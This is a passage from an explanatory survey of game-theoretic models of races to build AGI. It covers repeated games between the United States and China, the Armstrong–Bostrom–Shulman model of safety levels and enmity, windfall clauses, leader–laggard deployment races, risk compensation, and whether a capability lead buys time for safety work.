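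The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing. Suppose interim returns are equal, p is 0.9 and c is 10. A breach gains a country 1.6 from better odds if its rival notices after one round, and 10.4 if the rival takes ten rounds to notice. The second gain is more than c, so restraint no longer holds. Abraham and colleagues therefore consider verification even more important in repeated play than in the one-shot game.

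### Why cooperation weakens as AGI approaches

In the table, the gain from accelerating first grows as p falls, because a one-round lead is more likely to decide the race. The loss shrinks because there are fewer future rounds for punishment. As p approaches zero, the condition for restraint becomes c > k, as in the one-shot game.

Abraham and colleagues hold p constant and list this among the model's limits, since accumulating knowledge may make arrival more likely each round. A falling p can lead both countries to accelerate well before AGI is close. Suppose again that interim returns are equal and c is 10, and that both countries know p will eventually drop below 0.375 and stay there. Both will accelerate from then on. In the round before, neither country can secure its rival's future restraint by holding back, so both accelerate then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round,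 back to the start.

This unravelling does not occur if c exceeds k. A country would then lose by being the only one to accelerate, even in the last round before AGI, so restraint can last to the end. If c is less than k, restraint depends on both countries expecting the future to remain long enough.

The size of the temptation to defect matters as well as the timing. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) shows this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the chance of another round starts high and declines towards one half. Each player gets 2 a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The players can cooperate if defecting against a cooperator gets a player 4, but if it gets them 5, they never cooperate, even if another round is almost certain early on.

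People in laboratory games respond to these incentives in roughly the expected direction. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó had players repeat a prisoner's dilemma that ended at random, and they cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium. These results are only indirect evidence about a race to AGI, because an ordinary repeated game doesn't end in a prize or catastrophe.

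*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is another RAND paper that models the United States and China. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root includes the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation. In both papers, then, a large shared danger makes cooperation possible. They differ on repeated play, which can help or hurt cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model, depending on the interim returns and on whether the countries can punish each other.

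### Unequal countries and variable costs

Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries have identical payoffs. If each has its own k and c, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only when c exceeds k for both, as with the two unequally exposed firms earlier. A high average c is not enough. If k is 16 for both countries, and a catastrophe would harm one by 40 but the other by only 10 because it can shift more of the harm elsewhere, both still accelerate even though the average c is 25.

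They also assume that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If c is higher when both accelerate, the boundary for mutual restraint doesn't move, since it depends only on the value of c when one country accelerates alone. But holding back against an accelerating rival now lowers c. If c is 20 when one country accelerates and 40 when both do, holding back lowers it by 20 and sacrifices only 16, so restraint is dominant. If the values are 10 and 30, the game is chicken, and each country wants to do the opposite of the other.

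The payoffs assign no harm to baseline development, although Abraham and colleagues describe it as lower-risk, not riskless. If it also carried a shared harm, only the extra harm from accelerating would be weighed against k. A country that thinks AGI is very dangerous at any speed may therefore see little reason to slow down. The safer option would then be to stop development entirely, which neither country can do in this model.

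The danger may also grow with the prize, as Katzke and Futerman argue. If c rises in proportion to A − B, the gap between winning and losing, higher stakes don't move the boundary. When x is 0.3, restraint is an equilibrium if c is more than a fifth of that gap, whatever its size.

If second place were better than first, k would be negative and restraint would be the dominant strategy. Abraham and colleagues consider this possible, since a lagging country may benefit from the leader's efforts. Restraint would also be dominant if haste caused so many accidents and so much public opposition that the accelerating country became less likely to win.

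The outcome also depends on whether the countries choose simultaneously. If one country chooses first, the other can see its choice, and c exceeds k, the second country will match the first. The first therefore chooses Baseline, and the fragile equilibrium at c = 20 becomes the predicted outcome. This works only if the first country cannot quietly change its choice afterwards. Choosing in sequence doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the second country accelerates whatever the first does.

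### When countries are unsure of each other

In the model, both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. Small doubts about either can shrink the safe region. Suppose each country has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of c. A country that estimates c at just above 16 must consider that its rival may estimate it at just below 16 and accelerate regardless. It therefore accelerates as a precaution, which gives a country with a slightly higher estimate a reason to do the same. This continues up to 2k, or 32, where a country that thinks its rival is equally likely to accelerate or hold back is indifferent between the two. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that this kind of noise can lead players to the risk-dominant choice. Here, it would rule out restraint for any c between 16 and 32.

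Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study a different doubt, about the rival's motives. Each government knows its own cost of acquiring new weapons but not the other's. A few governments have costs so low that they would always arm. Governments with slightly higher costs arm because they might face one of these, governments with even higher costs arm because they might face one of those, and so on. If costs are spread evenly over their range, this chain reaches every government, however rare the ones that would always arm. An arms race is then certain, although both sides would very likely prefer mutual restraint. The chain breaks only if governments with low costs are rare enough.

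Talking can help even when promises can't be enforced. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which each government first sends either a conciliatory or an aggressive message. Governments with a moderate inclination to arm send the aggressive message, while those with the strongest and weakest inclinations send the conciliatory one. If the messages differ, both sides arm. If both are aggressive, neither arms, because each has learned that the other is not the type that would always arm. If both are conciliatory, most governments trust each other and hold back, at the risk of occasionally being deceived. When governments that would always arm are rare enough, talking cuts the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

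Some leaders do deceive in talks. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who in 1935 signed a naval accord with Britain that he did not intend to keep. They also note that talks don't help in a prisoner's dilemma. So talks without verification could help two countries racing to AGI only if c probably exceeds k for both.

Even people within one government may disagree about that. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a crisis over AGI. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

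## Choosing a level of safety: capability leads, enmity and the number of rivals

Most of the models covered so far give each actor two options, such as building or pausing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents the first formal model of an AI race, lets each developer choose how careful to be. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

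In this model, the winner's safety level, s, is the probability that its AI works as intended. If s is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. The losers' precautions don't change that chance, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A firm that would lose nearly everything by coming second has a high e even if it isn't hostile to its rivals. Enmity is the gap between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. In Papenhausen's model of two states, where a win is worth W, a loss −W and a disaster −D, e is 2W/(W + D), or 0.2 if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is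 good.

### How large a lead full safety requires

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The outcome then depends on the two most capable teams and on the gap between them, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore concedes when

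(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, that is, when s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to win, and its payoff from winning is s, so it chooses the highest level of safety at which the second team still concedes. That level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Full safety therefore requires a lead of at least e.

If two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader has a lead of 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. The second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2, but winning would then be worth just under 0.2 to it, and conceding is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so it concedes. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3, while conceding would be worth only 0.24. The second team would then choose to win, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 70 per cent. The leader can choose full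 safety without being overtaken only if its lead doubles to 0.6 or enmity halves to 0.3.

(When e is below 1, less safe equilibria exist too, in which the second team takes so few precautions that it would regret winning. The formula gives the safest equilibrium.)

When neither of two teams has a capability lead, both choose no safety at all and disaster is certain. Each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this equilibrium through a series of small cuts in safety. The result holds for any e above 0, however bad the disaster. Both teams would be better off with full safety, which would give each an average payoff of 1 − e/2.

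This is a bleaker conclusion than the one Papenhausen reaches for two equal states, which can sustain a pause once the danger is high enough. The conclusions differ because the actors must accept different amounts of danger to win. A state that breaks a mutual pause accepts the whole risk of superintelligence at once, which may outweigh the benefit of winning. A team in the Armstrong model can win by giving up a hundredth of its safety, which adds almost no danger, and its rival can then do the same.

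The assumption that the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory also matters. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) vary how strongly a small lead affects the chance of winning, and find that races are usually more dangerous when the effect is stronger. If luck also plays a part, a small cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, and even evenly matched teams may decide that it isn't worth the risk.

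### What the teams know

Luck enters the Armstrong model when teams don't know who is ahead. Suppose each of n teams knows only that capabilities range evenly from 0 to some maximum µ. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team wins one time in n, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

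s = µ/(en),

and if µ is at least en, every team chooses full safety. A high µ means that capability matters a lot compared with precautions, so cutting corners gains a team little.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. Weak teams therefore take more risks than capable ones, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

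| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams (n) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where true information does harm. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the race. If they know only their own, the danger comes from a weak winner, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely because every other team would have to be weak too. Once everyone's capabilities are known, the danger comes from a close second, which is common even among strong teams.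 Publishing capabilities therefore raises the risk when µ is 5, but lowers it when µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

The harm from publishing also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners if they discover they are close. Their 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reports that publishing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead is nearly decisive. In less decisive races, publishing is often safer.

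Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that real teams were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true of today's companies, which can test each other's released systems. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that internal capabilities often stay private, so a company may know its own position much better than its rivals'. This is the most dangerous of the three conditions when enmity and µ are both low.

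### More rivals, and racing at a loss

When everyone's capabilities are known, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the two best teams are likely to be closer together. Their average gap is µ/(n + 1), so it halves as the number of teams goes from two to five. Adding teams also increases the danger when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own. Each team then expects to win less often, so it is less likely to be harmed by its own safety cuts, which matter only if it wins. The exception, shown in the last two rows of the table, is when teams know only their own capability and µ is 5. A race between five teams is then safer than a race between two, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues still favour merging teams over splitting them up, and they think splitting would help only in very specific situations.

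In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. A catastrophe harms every firm, including any that left the race. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

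The paper identifies a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than this, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so because a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe too, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

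Suppose, for example, that safe AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −3 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is q, being first is worth (1 − q) − 3q, which is negative once q exceeds 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, being first is worth −0.2, but letting a rival build AGI at the same risk is worth −0.9. Each firm therefore still wants to be first, although all of them would prefer that nobody built it. A race with negative expected value is not necessarily a stag hunt, because a firm whose rivals all dropped out could take its time, bring q back below 25 per cent and profit from building AGI.

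Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on which side of the same critical number the number of firms falls. With few firms, according to the University of Chicago, more resources can make AGI safer because developers can spend more on safety as well as on capability. Limiting computing power in a concentrated industry could therefore make AGI less safe. Dziuda suggests that policy could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. The paper also finds that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some circumstances, so adding a competitor need not make a race worse if that competitor puts safety first.

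Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons competing labs go too fast. Each lab improves its chance at a commercial prize by speeding up, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Gan measures a lab's eagerness to race by how much an extra month of delay would have to improve safety before the lab accepted it. Adding labs raises this requirement if the industry's total danger at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger, labs may put less of their computing power into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

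None of these results is a complete case for mergers. Gan's benchmark, for instance, maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out consumers, who might pay more or get worse service if fewer labs competed.

### When one firm commits to safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to slower, safer development. Rivals that believe the commitment face less pressure and slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that AI companies may ask for regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, as well as out of public spirit.

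In the Armstrong model, the effect of a commitment depends on who makes it. In the example of two teams with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity e of 0.6, if the second team irrevocably commits to full safety, the leader can no longer be undercut, so it also chooses full safety and still wins. The leader's payoff rises from 0.5 to 1. The second team would have lost anyway, and its payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.4. With more than two teams, the next most capable team may take over as the challenger, so every team whose capability is within e of the leader's has to make the same commitment.

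A commitment by the leader reduces the danger less reliably, because a modest pledge can do more harm than either a complete one or none. If the leader promises a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the second team wins and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 70 per cent. If it promises full safety, the second team wins with a level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster then falls to about 30 per cent, but the leader's own payoff also falls, from 0.5 to 0.28. The leader would gain from promising full safety if its lead were only 0.1. Without the promise, competition would raise the chance of disaster to 83 per cent, and the leader would do better to lose to a rival with a safety level of almost 0.9 than to win that race.

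Gan's results also suggest that one lab's pledge of restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. When one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way. Their response depends on the structure of the prize, and they may not reinforce the first lab's restraint at all.

### Sharing the winner's gains

The lead that full safety requires equals e, so making defeat less harmful to the loser has the same effect as giving the leader a larger lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more specific remedy, the Windfall Clause, under which AI developers promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profit to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021)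 adds such a clause to the Armstrong model.

The winner donates a share τ of its prize and keeps the rest. Firms value the donation less than they would value the money, and a number d measures the difference on the same scale as enmity. If d is 0.2, donating the whole prize is worth 0.8 to every firm, winner or loser. Because the donated part is worth the same whoever wins, firms compete only for what the winner keeps. The clause reduces enmity from e to

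e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

and the leader's safety is its lead divided by this smaller number, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the formula to the same two teams, with a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 0.6 and d = 0.2.

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Second team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
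| 50% | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 56% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does best by pledging about 56 per cent, the smallest share that makes full safety possible. It gives away more than half of the prize, but it values the donations almost as much as the money and is now certain to avoid a disaster. Pledging more would leave it worse off without adding safety. Bova and colleagues show that a leader gains from a clause of this size whenever d is below 1/(1 + s), where s is its safety level without the clause. This limit is two-thirds in the example. A leader that is already completely safe gains nothing by joining.

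Firms could also sign before they know who will lead. They might turn out to be almost equal, so only a pledge of the entire prize guarantees full safety. With two firms, µ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, they still gain on average if d is no more than about 0.4. This limit on d rises as the race becomes more dangerous, because a safe outcome is then a bigger improvement. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous in order to encourage firms to sign.

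A firm would like the others to sign the clause while it stays out, so Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins. The clause may also be hard to enforce. A firm that builds transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it, and if its rivals expect this, the clause doesn't reduce their enmity. In the model, firms rarely want to abandon the clause when they learn each other's capabilities during the race. But this doesn't show that the winner will pay once it has won, when keeping the money no longer makes anyone less safe. Tan's model of early deployment also favours sharing the prize, which raises the same enforcement problem.

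### Choices over time, cheaper safety and dangerous losers

Fudenberg and Koh note that firms in the Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita models choose once and cannot react. They let firms react in another paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. Progress raises a firm's own profits, lowers its rival's and increases the chance of a disaster that destroys both firms. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium neither goes past the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

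If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Transparency is therefore more valuable here than in the Armstrong model, though the two models concern different information. In the Armstrong model, a leader who learns that a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners, while here a firm that learns its rival has stopped has less reason to continue. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also models timing, with leading and lagging states that decide when to deploy.

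The model makes another strong assumption, that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it instead reduces speed by k units, the lead needed for full safety becomes ke. Halving k would therefore have the same effect as halving enmity, and would be enough for full safety in the two-team example. Research that makes precautions less of a drag on speed could help even if firms remain just as competitive. The model also assumes that a team can eliminate all risk if it accepts enough delay. If nobody knows how to do that, even a team with a very large lead may cause a disaster.

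Some safety knowledge takes time to acquire, however much a lab spends. In Gan's model, this knowledge builds up month by month and protects every later system. In one scenario, racing labs face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Making each lab devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, rather than 5 per cent, lowers the chance to 54 per cent. Slowing all the labs to a common pace of research lowers it to 4 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that the share of computing power a lab devotes to safety may matter less than how fast the whole industry moves.

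The Armstrong model is probably too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' draft, the losers' precautions also affect the risk, and for plausible values the danger grows as their effect increases. Losers tend to be weaker teams, which cut more corners, and every team has some incentive to rely on the others' precautions. Even a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe would then not make the race safe.

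Gan considers labs that publish all their findings immediately, so that none can get ahead. They slow to the pace that is best for them jointly, because speeding up brings no advantage over rivals and each lab bears all the danger that its research adds. Equal teams in the Armstrong model instead abandon safety altogether, because each can still pull ahead by taking fewer precautions. Equality makes a race safer only if it also removes the reward for taking fewer precautions. Real open-source releases only partly remove that reward, because labs publish late and keep some of their research private.

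## Leaders and laggards between rival states

In the Armstrong model, a leader takes more care the further ahead it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can wait while research makes a technology safer. In this model, a state slightly behind its rival can be more dangerous than one that has caught up.

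### How the race works

Two states compete to deploy a new technology, such as a swarm of autonomous drones or a cyberweapon, and the first to succeed gains a strategic advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In the most relevant case, the leader starts at 2 and the laggard at 1.

In each period, both states choose at the same time whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys also chooses how powerful a version to use, up to the limit of its knowledge. The attempt may succeed, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster. Success or disaster ends the race. If both states deploy, the more powerful version goes first, and the other follows only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally powerful, the order is random. If the race continues, each state has a fixed chance of moving up one knowledge level before the next period.

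The risk of disaster depends on how far a state's knowledge exceeds the power of the version it deploys. A level-2 state can therefore deploy a level-1 version more safely than a level-1 state can. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk. Waiting lets a state learn more and deploy more safely, but it gives the rival time to learn too.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster costs both states 1, where e is again enmity, a number between 0 and 1. (A race that never ended would cost each state something less than e.)

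### When the leader waits and the laggard gambles

Suppose a state expects its rival to wait. Let L be the average loss it expects if it waits too, and let r be the share of its race-ending attempts that are disasters. An attempt that fails harmlessly changes nothing. An attempt that ends the race brings an average loss of r, because the loss is 0 for a success and 1 for a disaster. The state therefore waits when r is at least L.

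L depends on whether a state is ahead, level or behind. If the states are level and both wait until one masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing, so L is e/2. If one is ahead and advances are rare, the two are equally likely to make the next advance. The laggard then loses the race half the time and draws level half the time, so its L is the average of e and e/2, or 3e/4. The leader's L is e/4.

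The laggard has three times as much to gain from a gamble as the leader, but it must gamble with technology it barely understands. Both states wait throughout the race if r is at least 3e/4 for the laggard's version and at least e/2 for each version that level states can deploy. The leader needs no separate condition because it can deploy the same versions as level states and loses less by waiting than they do.

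The table applies this rule to states with an enmity of 0.9 and a 1 per cent chance of advancing in each period. The model has only one step between leader and laggard, so the laggard's chance of success represents how far behind it is. The last column gives the risk in the safest equilibrium.

| Position of the second state | Success per attempt | Disaster per attempt | r | L | Best choice if the rival waits | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
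|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 5% | 30% | 0.86 | 0.68 | Wait | 0% |
| Close behind | 20% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.68 | Deploy | 52% |
| Level | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.45 | Wait | 0% |

(Level states could also deploy a more powerful version, with a 30 per cent chance each of success and disaster, but r would still be 0.50.)

A laggard that is far behind has so little chance of winning that it prefers to wait. One that is close behind has a real chance, so it deploys without waiting. The leader then deploys its most powerful version too, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster. The race is therefore in the safe region, where both states wait, when they are level or far apart, but not when the gap is small. Low enough enmity also keeps the race in the safe region, because even a close laggard waits if enmity, e, is below about 0.8.

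A race can also become more dangerous when a laggard catches up. Suppose level states understand the weaker version so well that it has only a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. They both wait only if enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt ends the race is no more than 0.02. If an attempt ends the race one time in eight, enmity must be 0.16 or less. Above that, level states deploy the weaker version, although a laggard may still wait until it catches up. Their race then has about an 8 per cent chance of ending in disaster, because they may need several attempts.

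Closing the gap between leader and laggard can therefore raise or lower the danger, but reducing enmity never raises it. Stafford and colleagues find similar patterns when a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it, when even the highest knowledge level carries some risk, and when three or more states compete. They look at the safest equilibrium, so real rivals could end up in a more dangerous one. They also assume that each state responds only to current knowledge levels, which rules out the threats and promises that sustain restraint in repeated games.

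### When safer technology raises the risk

If a powerful technology becomes less risky, a state that was holding it back may deploy it, and its rival may take more risks in response. This offsetting effect is called risk compensation. The table shows it in a race with an enmity of 0.3, using the parameters of an example from Stafford and colleagues. The only thing that changes is the risk of deploying the most powerful version a state can build. A state at level 2 can always deploy a weaker version with a 5 per cent risk.

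| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead, and deploy the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if level, both deploy the most powerful | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version immediately | 17% |
| Just above 5% | Both deploy the most powerful version immediately | 5% |

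Cutting the risk from 22 to 16 per cent makes each deployment safer but the race four times as dangerous. Further cuts make the race less dangerous, because the states are already deploying the most powerful versions they have. But even when the risk is just above 5 per cent, the race is slightly more dangerous than it was at 22 per cent.

The effect can also fully cancel a safety gain. In a related model, introduced in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, the systems companies deploy can be just as risky several years after a safety breakthrough as they were before it.

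Safety advances are more likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter rivals may already be deploying their riskiest technology. They are most likely to backfire between milder rivals who have been holding back. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have hesitated to field for fear of killing civilians or accidentally escalating a crisis. After a partial improvement, governments might decide the weapons are safe enough to field even though substantial risks remain.

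*Notes on risk compensation* suggests a possible case in commercial AI. Training models on human feedback makes them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous models. This is hard to test, because nobody knows what the companies would have released otherwise.

None of this is a general argument against safety research. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

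### What each state knows

States in this model see each other's knowledge levels, but real weapons programmes are often secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues study secrecy by adding luck to the Armstrong model. A state's score is still its capability minus its level of safety, but a state whose score is higher by x wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mx)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, and as m grows, a state with even a tiny lead becomes certain to win.

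As in the Armstrong model, states never make the race safer by learning only their own strength. Whether they should then disclose it to each other depends on m. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, disclosure makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when above 6.

Disclosure is most useful early in a race, when nobody is sure what will work. Luck then plays a larger part in who wins, which makes close rivals much more careful if capabilities are public but does less to restrain weak states if capabilities are secret.

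The race for the atomic bomb became more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States then sharply increased its spending and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, gave less weight to safety.

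Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy, and suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States responded by building quickly. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, knowing that it was ahead, so mistaken fear cannot be the whole explanation.

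The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed the United States that it was close behind in space, and President Eisenhower made the delayed American satellite programme a priority. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and avoided setting off a race. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since the states also differed in wealth, alliances and much else.

The best policy also depends on who can cause a disaster. If states that lose the race can cause one too, moderately capable states may be more dangerous than weak ones. *Information in risky technology races* therefore recommends giving more capable actors incentives to be careful, for instance by sharing safety knowledge. Sharing it calls for caution, though, because a state that had been holding back might respond by deploying, an effect known as risk compensation.

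### Whether a lead buys time

Several recent proposals resemble Aschenbrenner's, in which the United States builds a long lead and uses part of it for safety. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending the American lead over China to gain negotiating leverage and time to manage risks. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that democracies must lead and should avoid helping China catch up.

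Estimates of the current US lead over China in AI vary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts it at seven months and attributes it partly to export controls. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's best models were several months or more behind. That same month, Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reported a much smaller gap, citing a Stanford study.

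A lead of six months might allow a pause of more than six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If its own research closes a fixed amount a of the gap each month and learning closes a share d of whatever gap remains, a leader with a lead of G can stop for

ln(1 + dG/a)/d months

before the follower catches up. Learning slows as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to copy.

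In Gan's main example, a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause. Both numbers are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they imply that about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning. If the share were half, the simple formula would give a pause of about eight months. A leader that slows without stopping also uses up this time, even if the follower never overtakes it.

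The leader's gain from a pause depends heavily on what happens after it wins. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause devoted to safety research cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, but only from 99 to 94 per cent if the follower carries on regardless.

It also matters when the leader slows down. A monthly limit on risk makes the leader's own programme safer but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader late in the race and lets a less careful follower catch up. A wider lead helps in these calculations. If better security halved the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, the longest possible pause would grow from 12 to about 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe after such a pause would fall from 29 to 18 per cent.

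Gan fixes the follower's research programme in advance, so the leader's attempt to widen its lead can't provoke the follower to try harder. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that such an attempt might provoke a rival. They see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if the United States insists that a race is under way. A race would leave less time for safety research and encourage secrecy. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to work on safety. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also warns that foreign governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep pace with the United States.

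Chan's testimony supports part of this reply. He says that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming for AGI. But a government's present goals are weak evidence of what it would do if a rival came close to superintelligence. The missile race is a better reason to worry about provocation, since an apparent Soviet lead made the United States build faster. Similarly, in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

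The case for a lead is therefore strongest if the rival would race anyway and the leader would actually slow down. If the rival's effort depends on how threatened it feels, widening the gap may be self-defeating. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.9, the close laggard stops gambling if the leader pulls far enough ahead to cut the laggard's chance of success from 20 to 12 per cent. But if pulling ahead also raises enmity above 0.95, the laggard still gambles.

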